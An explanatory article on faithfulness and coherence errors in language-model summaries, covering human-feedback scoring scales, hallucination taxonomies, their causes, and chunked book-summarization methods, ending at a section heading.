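# Accuracy and coherence failures in language model summaries, and what preference training does about them

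## What a good summary has to do

Automatic summarization uses computers to shorten a text while keeping what matters in it. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and most of the earlier systems picked sentences out of a document and strung them together. Large language models are neural networks that have learned from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. When asked to summarize a news article or a long email thread, they write new prose, which is usually fluent.

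Faults in a fluent summary can be hard to notice. Some summaries written by language models make claims the original doesn't support, some make little sense to anyone who hasn't read the original, and some omit what the reader needed. Developers try to reduce these faults with preference training, which fits a model to judgments of which of two outputs is better. OpenAI tried this on summaries at scale in 2020, two years before it released ChatGPT, so summarization has one of the longer records of what the method does and doesn't fix.

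### Sources, summaries and reference summaries

A summary condenses a source, which may be text or other material. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) defines summarization as distilling the most important information from one or more sources into an abridged version for a particular user and task. The user and task matter because a summary that suits someone skimming the news may be useless to someone with a specific question about the same article. Some summarization systems take such a question as part of their input.

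An extractive summary copies passages from the source, while an abstractive one restates the source in new words. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both with a news article about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk untethered on top of the Orlando Eye, a 400-foot observation wheel, as it turned. Their extractive summary copies three whole sentences. It opens with "Tough challenge:", apparently the start of a photo caption, and never gives Wallenda's first name, because the sentences that include it were not selected. The abstractive summary names him, the wheel and the date, and covers his earlier walks across the Grand Canyon, over Niagara Falls and between Chicago skyscrapers in one sentence.

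The article also has a reference summary, a human-written summary that comes with a dataset and that researchers use as an example for a model or as a comparison for its output. It says that Wallenda will stage "his next stunt" on April 29 but doesn't mention the wheel, so readers can't tell what the stunt is. It also describes the Chicago walk as a live television event and dates the death of his great-grandfather, Karl Wallenda, to 1978. Neither detail is in the article as Zhang and colleagues print it, which gives Karl's age when he fell (73) but not the year.

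Karl Wallenda did die in 1978, so the date in the summary is factual, meaning true of the world. But the summary is not faithful, because a faithful summary contains only claims that the source supports, and the source does not support the date. Researchers mostly judge summaries by faithfulness. People who ask for a summary want to know what the document says, and a judge can check a claim against the document without researching the world. A model that supplies a correct year from memory may also supply a wrong one another time, in the same confident tone. The usual word for a claim that the source contradicts or does not support is hallucination, even if the claim is true.

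Copying sentences from the source lowers the risk of an unsupported claim but does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues call extractive summaries inherently faithful, though prone to redundancy and incoherence, and regard hallucination as a problem of abstractive systems. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) disputes that extractive summaries are inherently faithful, because a copied sentence can mislead out of context, for instance when a "he" ends up next to the wrong man. Copying can also make a summary harder to read, as the Wallenda extract shows.

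Reference summaries are also an unreliable standard. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) tested ten language models on two standard news collections, and human annotators judged the collections' reference summaries to be worse than the output of most automatic systems. Beating the human reference can therefore be weak evidence that a model summarizes well. The researchers hired freelance writers to produce summaries worth comparing against, and annotators rated the best model about level with those writers.

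### How a language model comes to summarize

A model learns to summarize in stages. In pretraining, as Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026), it repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a large text collection, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its learned numerical weights, to reduce the errors. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate examples. For summarization, these are sources paired with reference summaries, and the procedure raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the reference, given the source and the words before it.

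Preference training uses comparisons instead of examples. Each comparison is a preference pair, two summaries of the same source with one marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to write summaries like those marked better. The marking can come from a labeler, a person paid to compare or score summaries, or from another program, and the choice between them matters a great deal.

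Developers still build models in roughly this order. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical steps after pretraining as supervised fine-tuning, then training directly on preference pairs, and third, reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own outputs). *Olmo 3* (2025), which reports on a family of openly released models, has the same three stages, and its reinforcement learning relies on rewards that a program can verify. Unlike a sum, a summary has no answer key to verify against, which is one reason training models to write summaries has depended so much on judgments of better and worse.

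A model does not need much training specifically on summarization. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* found that a model's ability to summarize on request depended more on instruction tuning, which is further training on following many kinds of instructions, than on the model's size.

OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a web post about the 2020 work, explains that imitation isn't enough because developers usually want high-quality answers, not just text that resembles what people write. A model trained to predict what a person would say might make up facts when it is unsure. The examples it learns from may also be poor. OpenAI worked mainly with Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary of their own. One 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics ended his by asking whether it was too late to become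 a "gymnaste", and supervised fine-tuning treats that summary, including the misspelling, as an example to imitate.

### The four scores

A preference says which summary won and nothing about why. To see what their training had changed, the OpenAI researchers also asked labelers to score individual summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The company had hired about 80 contractors for the project and paid them by the hour, whatever number of summaries they got through. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper on the work, sets out what scores of 1, 4 and 7 mean on each scale:

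| Scale | Question for the labeler | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | How easy is the summary to understand on its own? | Impossible to understand | Errors or confusing wording make it somewhat hard to understand | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Do the facts in the summary match the post? | Entirely wrong or invented, or the opposite of the post | At least one substantial claim that is absent from the post or contradicts it | No incorrect statements and no misleading implications |
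| Coverage | How much of the post's important information is there? | Nothing relevant to the post | At least one important piece of information is missing | Everything important for understanding the situation |
| Overall | How well does the summary represent the post? | Terrible | Okay, with room for significant improvement | Excellent |

Accuracy has an extra rule that a summary containing any statement the post does not support, however small, can score at most 5 out of 7. This makes the scale easy to misread, because a 5 sounds respectable even though a summary with a hallucination can receive it. An average accuracy of 6 could mean that every summary is nearly perfect, or that half contain a small invention. The share of summaries scoring above 5 is therefore a better guide to how many are faithful than the average.

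The scales also differ in what a labeler compares. Coherence concerns the summary alone, so a well-written fabrication can earn a 7. For accuracy, the labeler checks each claim in the summary against the post. For coverage, the labeler checks whether the summary includes the post's important points. Coverage also includes the post's purpose, so if the writer was asking for advice, a good summary should make that clear.

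Length has no separate scale, and a summary that repeated a clear post in full would do very well on the first three scales. OpenAI acknowledges that people trade conciseness against coverage differently and that the best length depends on the summary's purpose. Such judgments go into the overall score. For that score, labelers could weigh the other three as they saw fit and add anything else they thought important, rather than taking an average.

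Other researchers divide quality slightly differently. Zhang and colleagues list the usual four dimensions as coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency corresponds roughly to OpenAI's accuracy and relevance to its coverage, while OpenAI includes fluency in coherence. The 2020 definitions were still in use in 2026, when *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, a paper on the mechanics of training from human feedback, reprinted them almost unchanged among its example prompts for a language model.

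The four scores were for evaluation only. When the same labelers compared pairs of summaries to produce training data, they used a looser list of criteria: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the items near the top. "Accuracy" here meant containing the same information as the post, which combines faithfulness and coverage. Labelers had to weigh all these criteria and make a single choice between the two summaries. The paper includes a pair in which one summary was more accurate and the other covered more, and the labelers split four to three. A model trained on such choices learns some tradeoff between accuracy and coverage that was never written down.

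### One post, several summaries

A post from the Reddit collection shows how the scores come apart. A woman had forgotten to give her boss her schedule and wrote about the trouble this caused. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* prints seven summaries of her post with their scores, and three of them are enough to make the point:

| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model | 5 | 3 |
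| The post's title, used as a summary | 7 | 3 |
| One summary from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback | 7 | 6 |

The supervised model, which had learned to summarize by imitating reference summaries, wrote that she was scheduled for the wrong week. This is a plausible scheduling problem, but not the one she had. The labeler gave the summary a 5, which implies that they considered the mistake small, since a substantial unsupported claim should lower the score to 4. That is debatable, because a reader who relied on the summary would misunderstand what had gone wrong. The line between a small error and a substantial one is a matter of judgment throughout this kind of scoring.

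The title scored higher than the supervised summary on accuracy, with a full 7, but no higher on coverage. It has no errors because it says so little. This is a problem for measuring progress by counting hallucinations, since a system could reach a count of zero by printing titles. The supervised summary looks even worse by comparison, because it said more and made an error without scoring higher on coverage.

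The human-feedback summary was as accurate as the title and covered much more of the story without inventing anything. This is the result one would hope for from preference training, but one summary of one post cannot show how often the training has this effect.

A summary can also score high on coverage but lower on accuracy. For another post in the same appendix, the human reference summary scored 7 for coverage and 4 for accuracy because it included everything important but also made at least one substantial claim that the post did not support. This probably happens because people who summarize their own posts draw on facts about their lives that they left out of the post. Neither a labeler nor a model in supervised fine-tuning can distinguish those additions from inventions.

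Coverage and accuracy conflict because every claim a model adds to a summary is another chance to be wrong. Coherence complicates this, since clear and confident prose makes an unsupported claim easier to believe and may make a labeler less inclined to check it. A labeler who picks the better of two summaries judges coverage, accuracy and coherence all at once, and may well pick the fuller, smoother one despite a small error. Türkoğlu advises engineers to test factual accuracy separately from whether an answer sounds helpful. The same caution applies to any report that people preferred a model's summaries, because the preference alone doesn't show which of these failures the training reduced or whether it made the others worse.

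## Claims the source does not support

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sets a strict rule for judging whether a summary is faithful. A summary fails if it contains any word or phrase that the source does not support. The rule permits paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the source, and most of the hard cases are about how far inference can go.

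### Hard cases

A news article named a man called Kevin O'Malley but did not give his job, and a model's summary of the article called him the Irish ambassador. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, came across this while going through the errors of a model they had trained. They accept that O'Malley was an Irish ambassador and still count the title as an error, because they think a model should not add details that the article leaves out. On their reading the summary was factual but not faithful. (Even "factual" needs some charity. This is probably the Kevin O'Malley who served as US ambassador to Ireland from 2014 to 2017, and "Irish ambassador" would normally mean someone who represents Ireland.)

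A summary can contradict its source and still be true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful to the passage. Conversely, a summary that repeats a false claim from its source is faithful but not factual. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sets that possibility aside by assuming that news articles are correct. This assumption is reasonable for edited news but not for Reddit posts or legal complaints.

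Claims inferred from the source are harder to classify. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that gave the number of fugitives in a story as three. A search of the source for that number in any form would find nothing, but the story did involve three fugitives, so the summary is faithful. By contrast, if an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting them, Maynez and colleagues count a journalist's use of "President Obama" as a hallucination because it goes beyond the article.

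The difference seems to be that someone with only the article could work out that there were three fugitives but not who was president. Readers also bring ordinary knowledge to an article, so every project has to decide how much of it to allow. *LongNovel* (2026), a test set for finding hallucinations in summaries of novels, allows reasonable inference, simplified motives and broad descriptions of events. It also allows a summary to present one event as the cause of another if the link makes sense in context, though a stricter judge would call some of those links invented.

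### Contradicted or merely absent

Maynez and colleagues distinguish between unsupported claims that misuse material from the source, which they call intrinsic hallucinations, and those that add material not found in it, which they call extrinsic. One article they studied reported that the Conservatives had chosen Zac Goldsmith as their candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because the article describes Khan as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival. Another system named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because nobody called Nigel appears in the article.

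Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, restate the division in terms that are easier to apply. An error is intrinsic if the source contradicts the claim, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Their example is an article about a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. A summary of it makes an intrinsic error by moving the earthquake to central Italy, and an extrinsic one by adding that at least seven people died and more than 100 were injured.

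The two definitions sometimes classify the same error differently. One summary of the London article described Goldsmith as a "Former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because its words come from the article, but they object only that the article does not confirm it, which would make it extrinsic by Huang and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues' own earthquake example is also debatable, because the article mentions that there were no immediate reports of injuries or damage, and some readers would take that as contradicting the casualties. Both definitions remain in use, so a reader comparing two papers' counts of intrinsic errors should check which one each paper used.

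Bao and colleagues added categories for how much an error matters. They had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, mark up 660 summaries from ten models, and chose material on which automatic detectors tended to disagree. The annotators could give a doubtful passage one of these labels:

- Questionable: it is not clear that the passage is a hallucination, and people will differ.
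- Benign: the passage is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic backs it up and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- Unwanted: the passage is clearly a hallucination and is not benign. An unwanted hallucination is intrinsic if the source contradicts it, and extrinsic if it is neither supported nor true.

O'Malley's title would probably be benign under this scheme. An annotator who thought it true could not label it extrinsic, so "extrinsic" has yet another meaning here. The odorless water is hard to label because common knowledge supports the claim but the source contradicts it. The label depends on whether the annotator thinks a reader would mind.

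The annotators found the middle categories difficult. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent with the source or unwanted, and fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate category. They report that agreement could be as low as zero before the annotators discussed their disagreements. If specialists with time to discuss disagreements do no better than this, a labeler working quickly through pairs of summaries will not apply these distinctions reliably.

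### The forms an error takes

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses a scheme from linguistics to sort errors by which part of the statement is wrong. A sentence can be wrong about the event or relation it describes, who or what takes part, or any circumstances it gives, such as time and place. The connections between sentences can also be wrong, even when each sentence is right.

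They illustrate the scheme with a short passage about vaccines. In it, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. Scientists first sequenced the virus's DNA, then identified possible vaccines, and finally ran successful trials. In the passage, scientists also think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready by the end of the current year, although trials have begun. The examples below paraphrase theirs.

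| FRANK's type | What is wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation | The verb or other predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or degree of certainty | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun or similar word refers to the wrong thing, or to nothing | "They say" follows a sentence that contains no people |
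| Discourse link | The order of events, or what caused what | Scientists must run successful trials and then sequence the DNA |
| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

The out-of-article type corresponds to extrinsic errors. Most of the other types rework something in the source, and these can be hard to spot because the names and topics look right.

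Errors about people often come from merging facts. *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes a summary in which three women were charged with trying to join ISIS. In the source, only one of them faced that charge, and the other two were arrested on separate terrorism-related charges. Huang and colleagues give a toy example of the same error. If Jenny likes dancing and Bob likes playing football, a system may report that Jenny likes playing football.

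Strong models still get numbers and names wrong. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models of early 2026 to write an abstract for the team's own unpublished paper. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the number of linguistic metrics as eight instead of seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro misnamed a fact-checking method. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to human summaries, but according to the paper, GPT had.

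A summary can misstate how events are related by combining two statements that are each correct. Roit and colleagues give an example in which a company's operating profits fell "for the second year in a row". The article covers a recent fall in earnings and a warning from the year before. The summary treats the warning as another decline, which a reader would understand as a trend.

Invented details are often small. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025), Qwen2.5 stated that a patient was 45, although the hospital discharge report gave no age. (The paper also counts omitted details as hallucinations, whereas most other work treats them as failures of coverage.) Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that their raters had rejected as unsupported. Of these, 28 had only a local addition, mostly a name, number, place or role like O'Malley's. Five contained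 a contradiction and five a major invention.

A summary can also state a hedged finding as certain. FRANK has no separate type for this and counts it as a circumstance error, a category that includes errors of modality (whether a statement presents something as certain, likely or merely possible). If a summary of the vaccine passage said that no COVID-19 vaccine would be ready that year, every name and date in it would be right, but it would present as fact a forecast that scientists had called likely. When Liu and colleagues had models summarize research papers for the public, they told the models not to turn "may be associated with" into "causes".

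The mix of error types depends on the data and the models. Pagnoni and colleagues had people check 2,250 summaries from systems built before today's large language models. Entity and coreference errors were the most common on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries of about three sentences. Out-of-article and entity errors were the most common on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. This breakdown is rough because the annotators agreed only moderately on the type of an error, even when all of them saw one. *HALoGEN* (2025) tested newer models and examined 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the more capable ones. Grammatical errors were rare in this sample, but wrong entities and wrong predicates were still common.

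### Why models make these errors

One cause of unsupported claims is the way models learn from examples. For each word of a reference summary, supervised fine-tuning penalizes the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* points out that this objective does not distinguish between important errors, such as making up facts, and unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

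Suppose the reference reads "Police arrested two men". If the model gives "arrested" a probability of 0.6 and "detained" the remaining 0.4, the training penalty for that word is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms). The penalty is the same if the model gives "two" a probability of 0.6 and "three" the remaining 0.4, even though "detained" would have been fine and "three" would have been false.

The reference summaries are another cause, because many of them contain claims that their sources do not support. XSum, a dataset of more than 200,000 news articles, uses the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source. The opening often contains a full name, a year or a place that the rest does not repeat, so the summary includes details that are missing from the source. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 XSum references, 76.9% contained something that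 the rest of the article did not support. Roit and colleagues, citing that study, say that only 20% of references are entailed by their articles, meaning that they follow from them. Their own raters accepted 23.6% in a sample of 100. The exact share of supported references depends on the judges, but it is below a quarter in all three results.

CNN/DailyMail has a milder version of the problem. OpenAI's labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary so often that the researchers suspected a mistake. They checked the 20 references, out of 143, that were rated at least three points lower than the first three sentences on the seven-point scale. Ten contained information that was not in the article, and 13 left out a key point, probably because the references were "highlights" from the news sites, not summaries written from the article alone. The researchers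 checked only the worst-rated references, so ten in 20 is not an estimate for the whole collection.

Training on such pairs teaches a model that summaries contain details that aren't in the source. A journalist who adds a year has usually checked it, but a model adds whichever year is probable. Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic additions in 73% of the reference summaries and in 63% to 72% of the four systems' summaries. They presumed the journalists' additions were true without checking them, but they did check the systems' output. Even for the best system, more than 90% of the hallucinations were wrong.

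Poor references can't fully explain the hallucinations, though. Only 7.4% of the references the systems learned from garbled the article (an intrinsic hallucination), compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' own summaries. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) cites similar evidence that conversational models such as GPT-2 had a higher rate of hallucination than their training data.

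Models also add background knowledge from pretraining to their summaries. The pretraining text that helps a model interpret an article also gives it plausible details to add. The London article did not give the year of the election. A version of GPT fine-tuned by Maynez and colleagues correctly added that it was 2016, but in the same sentence invented a Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin who wanted to be Labour's candidate. Pretraining still helped on balance, since the system that started from a pretrained model was the most faithful of the four they had people assess.

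It is less clear which of these causes matter most in current models. Most people now ask a general-purpose model for a summary instead of fine-tuning one on XSum, so the flaws of particular reference collections probably matter less than before. Consistent with this, 11 of the 17 extrinsic errors in the *HALoGEN* sample came from a single small model with 7 billion parameters, which suggests that when stronger models make errors, they mostly misstate the source. However, the sample is small, and the comparison does not separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training.

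Liu and colleagues list eight errors in the five model-written abstracts they collected for one paper. Six of the errors replace something in the paper with something else. The other two add unsupported detail, such as a range of scores for one method that the paper never reports. The paper was unpublished, so none of the models could have remembered it. Some of the replacements may have happened because the models favored familiar terms, as when Claude replaced Krippendorff's alpha with the better-known Cohen's kappa and Gemini changed "FaStFact" to "FactCheck". This is a guess from five summaries of one document, but if it is right, background knowledge could cause errors even when the source is new.

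The length of the source and the need to combine information seem to matter too. In Liu and colleagues' tests on research papers, human-written summaries were more faithful than the models', and the gap was more than twice as large for the longest third of the papers as for the shortest third. They also conclude that human-written summaries are more reliable particularly for claims that involve reasoning or synthesis, where no single sentence of the source contains the answer.

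Other recent papers disagree about whether a model's familiarity with the source causes errors or prevents them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) warns that a model's prior knowledge of a famous book can interfere with its use of the supplied text, though it notes that models tend to favor that text over what they remember. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) assumes, without testing, that models make more errors when the source lies outside their knowledge. Each could be right about a different kind of error. Settling the question would require giving the same model familiar and unfamiliar sources of equal difficulty.

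### Whether a true addition is an error

Researchers disagree about the O'Malley case. Roit and colleagues want models to leave such details out. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary and are true given the document and associated background knowledge. They argue that people have always summarized this way. Writing a good match report requires an understanding of the sport, and a summary for a particular audience has to reflect what that audience knows.

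The best recent evidence for tolerating unsupported claims comes from Liu and colleagues. They split summaries into claims and used four automatic methods to check each one, first against the source alone and then against the source plus web pages. On SciNews, a collection of research papers with summaries for the general public, the human-written summaries scored 0.689 against the source alone, while the five models averaged 0.741. With web evidence included, the human summaries scored higher than the models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human writers had explained the science with true background information, which the source-only check counted against them. On the other four collections, the human summaries scored higher under both checks.

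This shows that checking against the source alone can penalize good explanatory writing. It is weaker evidence for the further claim that people add context on purpose while models fabricate, because the scores are averages and nobody asked the writers what they intended. The same language model, GPT-5.4, did the verification for all four methods, so the methods are not fully independent.

The case for strictness starts from the reader's need to know what the document says. A model that quietly corrects a mistake in a witness statement or a draft contract has misreported it, as in the odorless water example. An added detail can also describe the wrong person, since many people share a name and the article may not make clear which of them it means. Readers cannot tell good additions from bad ones without doing the research that the summary should have saved them. In Maynez and colleagues'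 study, most of the systems' additions were wrong. Models have far more background knowledge now, so that rate should not carry over, but readers would still have to check the additions themselves.

True additions are also hard to catch automatically. Qi and colleagues took correct summaries and inserted a phrase after a name, such as the true "a city of the United Kingdom" or the false "a city in America" after Belfast. They then asked language models to distinguish summaries with true additions, summaries with false additions, and clean summaries. The models' own knowledge biased their judgments, and they had the most trouble with true additions. Similarly, the automatic checker used by Roit and colleagues accepted most of the small additions that their raters rejected. A developer who wants a strict standard therefore can't assume that an automatic judge will apply it.

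Much of the disagreement goes away when the request is specific. Liu and colleagues' instructions for four of their five collections forbade anything absent from the source, so even a true addition is an error there. Their instructions for SciNews asked for short definitions of technical terms, which a paper written for specialists may not contain. When a request doesn't say whether additions are allowed, forbidding them seems the safer default, because readers can look up missing background more easily than they can notice a false addition. OpenAI's accuracy scale is strict, since its cap of 5 applies to true additions too.

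Which kinds of hallucination are counted affects how models compare. In Bao and colleagues' test of ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate when only unwanted hallucinations counted. It fell to joint seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too, largely because it made many additions that the annotators considered harmless.

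## Summaries that do not hold together

A summary can be free of unsupported claims and still be impossible to follow. Suppose that in a novel, a girl named Nora discovers that her uncle Victor sank the family's fishing boat for the insurance money. Her teacher, Mr. Hale, has the logbook that proves it and refuses to hand it over. Victor burns down the school to destroy the logbook, and Nora's mother sells her bakery to pay for the lawsuit that follows. A model might summarize the novel like this:

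> Mr. Hale refuses to hand over the logbook. Victor sets fire to the school. Nora's mother sells the bakery.

Each sentence is grammatical and accurate, but someone who hasn't read the novel can't tell who Mr. Hale is, why the logbook matters, or how a school fire relates to a bakery. The summary lacks coherence, which is how easy a summary is to understand on its own.

The summary is hard to follow because its sentences don't connect, even though each one is grammatical and faithful to the source. The model could have made it easier to follow by adding that Victor burned down the school because he hated his old teachers, but that explanation would have been false.

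Coverage is harder to separate from coherence, since a summary can fail at either by leaving something out. A summary that mentions the logbook without explaining what the logbook proves is incoherent, and its reader will notice at once. If it never mentions the logbook, the gap is in coverage and the reader won't notice. Deleting the sentence about Mr. Hale would make the example more coherent but lower its coverage, so a model can improve its coherence by writing less, just as it can improve its accuracy.

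### Marking where readers get lost

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, start from the linguist Tanya Reinhart's three conditions for a coherent text: its sentences are connected, consistent with each other and relevant. They studied summaries of books and film scripts, and the summaries averaged about 35 to 40 sentences. The book summaries came from two versions of a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to summarize books, and the film summaries came from a smaller system.

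Goyal and colleagues first asked three crowd workers to rate the overall coherence of 100 summaries from 1 to 5. The workers barely agreed: Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19, compared with 0.48 in a similar exercise on news summaries. The researchers then had workers read a few sentences at a time, mark each faulty passage and name the fault. This time, alpha was 0.69 on whether a segment contained any coherence error. The resulting collection has about 9,600 marked passages across 6,600 sentences from 150 summaries.

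The scheme has four coherence errors:

- A new character appears without an introduction.
- The summary refers to an event or object as if the reader already knew about it. In one summary, an artist writes to a Mrs. Morrison to express sympathy for her husband's suicide, which is the first the reader hears of it.
- The scene changes abruptly.
- One statement contradicts another.

Repetition, bad grammar and unclear pronouns count separately, as language errors.

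The first three coherence errors were by far the most common, and a model's summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* has all of them. Miss Manette wants to travel to France to restore her father "to life", and a Mr. Lorry explains where her father is. The next paragraph opens in a courtroom, where a Mr. Darnay is on trial for treason. A reader can't tell why the father needs restoring to life, who Lorry and Darnay are, or what became of Miss Manette. The human-written summary opens the same scene by giving the year and describing Darnay as a young Frenchman, then names Lucie Manette and her father as witnesses, which connects the trial to the earlier events.

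Stories that GPT-3 made up had almost none of these errors; their main problem was repetition. This is probably because a model making up a story has only its own text to draw on, so it has usually introduced anyone it mentions. A model writing a summary also draws on the source, where Mr. Lorry is already familiar, and has to cover distant parts of the plot in a few sentences.

Goyal and colleagues also found that a summary's overall rating correlated more strongly with its marked language errors (−0.34) than with its coherence errors (−0.26), and hardly at all with abrupt scene changes. A single coherence score from raters, like the one OpenAI collected, may therefore largely measure grammar.

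### Summarizing a book in pieces

Every language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 had a limit of about 8,000 tokens. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two procedures for summarizing books that averaged 190,000 tokens. Both begin by cutting the book into chunks that end at sentence boundaries.

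Hierarchical merging works upward from the chunks:

1. The model summarizes each chunk separately.
2. It merges neighboring summaries into one. The prompt can include earlier merged summaries as context.
3. It merges the merged summaries in the same way, and repeats this until one summary of the whole book remains.

Incremental updating goes through the book in order:

1. The model summarizes the first chunk.
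2. It receives this summary together with the second chunk, and updates the summary to include what is new and important.
3. It does the same for each later chunk. Whenever the summary grows past a set length, the model compresses it before going on.

With chunks of 4,096 tokens, an average book in the collection has 47 chunks, so the second procedure rewrites the summary at least 46 times.

Chang and colleagues bought 100 books published within the previous year, for which they could find no online summaries that a model might have memorized. GPT-4 summarized each book both ways. Four experienced proofreaders who had not read the books marked whatever confused them in the summaries and wrote a question about it. They marked 840 errors in the 100 updated summaries and 353 in the 100 merged ones. The researchers sorted the errors into eight types. The examples below are paraphrases, and the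 rates are errors per 100 sentences.

| Type | What is wrong | Example, with the reader's question | Updating | Merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity omission | A person, object or place lacks needed context | A mysterious man tells Proctor about "Arrivalism". Who is he? | 7.3 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | Guards capture Proctor on a mission to find Caeli. What happened to Caeli? | 4.25 | 2.27 |
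| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | Proctor asks Callista about an investigation. Why would she know about it? | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The time or point of view jumps | Thea settles into her new home. Why has the story moved to her? | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | Similar information appears again | Proctor seeks money for a school roof, twice. Why repeat it? | 2.12 | 1.18 |
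| Salience | A detail does not contribute to the main plot | A man flees and a chase follows on a pier. Why does it matter? | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Parts of the story contradict each other | Proctor's brother marries Cynthia. Isn't she their mother? | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Spelling, grammar or wording is faulty | "Despite" her love for a man, Deborah is heartbroken by his decision. Why "despite"? | 0.82 | 0.71 |

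The three kinds of omission together make up about 65% of the errors in summaries made by updating and 57% in those made by merging. Grammatical errors had almost disappeared since the models that Goyal and colleagues studied, but summaries still mentioned people and events without explaining them.

Some of the marks are doubtful. When annotators checked each other's work, they agreed with 79.7% of it. They also hadn't read the books, so they couldn't tell whether something confusing was a flaw in the summary or intended by the author, who may, for example, want a character to stay mysterious for a while. This shouldn't much affect the comparison between the two procedures, since both summarized the same books.

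### Why each procedure breaks

One worry about merging is that the model summarizes later chunks without knowing what came before. A chunk near the end of a novel may mention Cynthia many times without repeating that she is the hero's mother. Two chunk summaries can then give incompatible accounts of her, and the model that merges them cannot check the book to see which is right. This may be why inconsistency was the only type of error for which merging did no better than updating. But the gap was only 0.06 per 100 sentences, so it is safer to call it a tie than a weakness of merging.

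Updating led to more errors of nearly every type than merging, although it was supposed to fix this problem by always giving the model a summary of the story so far. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the instructions for updating are harder to follow. At every step, the model has to decide what to add from the new chunk, what to discard and whether to reorganize the summary, whereas merging only requires it to summarize or combine. Compression probably adds to the errors. If the model cuts the sentence that introduced a character but keeps a later mention, it can't restore the introduction, because it has already moved past the chunk that contained it.

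An experiment with larger chunks fits this explanation. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 check each sentence for the eight types of error, giving it the whole summary as context, to avoid paying annotators each time. A summary's BooookScore is the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 finds no error. People agreed with 78.2% of the errors GPT-4 marked, about the same rate as for errors marked by human annotators.

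| Claude 2 | Chunks of 2,048 tokens | Chunks of 88,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updating | 78.6 | 90.9 |
| Merging | 91.1 | 90.3 |

For an average book, the larger chunks reduced the number of updates from about 92 to two, and the disadvantage of updating disappeared. Merging did not improve with larger chunks. Length may partly explain the improvement in updating, because the updated summaries also shrank from 657 tokens to 494 on average, and a shorter summary has fewer characters to introduce. In at least one case, Claude 2 with large chunks also left out important material from earlier in the book.

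The same four annotators then compared the two kinds of GPT-4 summary directly. They preferred merging for structure (59% to 35%) but updating for detail (83% to 11%). Overall, they preferred merging by only 54% to 44%, even though its summaries had fewer than half as many marked errors. Some annotators accepted less coherence for more detail. A model trained on choices like these would learn rather little about coherence.

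### Models that read the whole book

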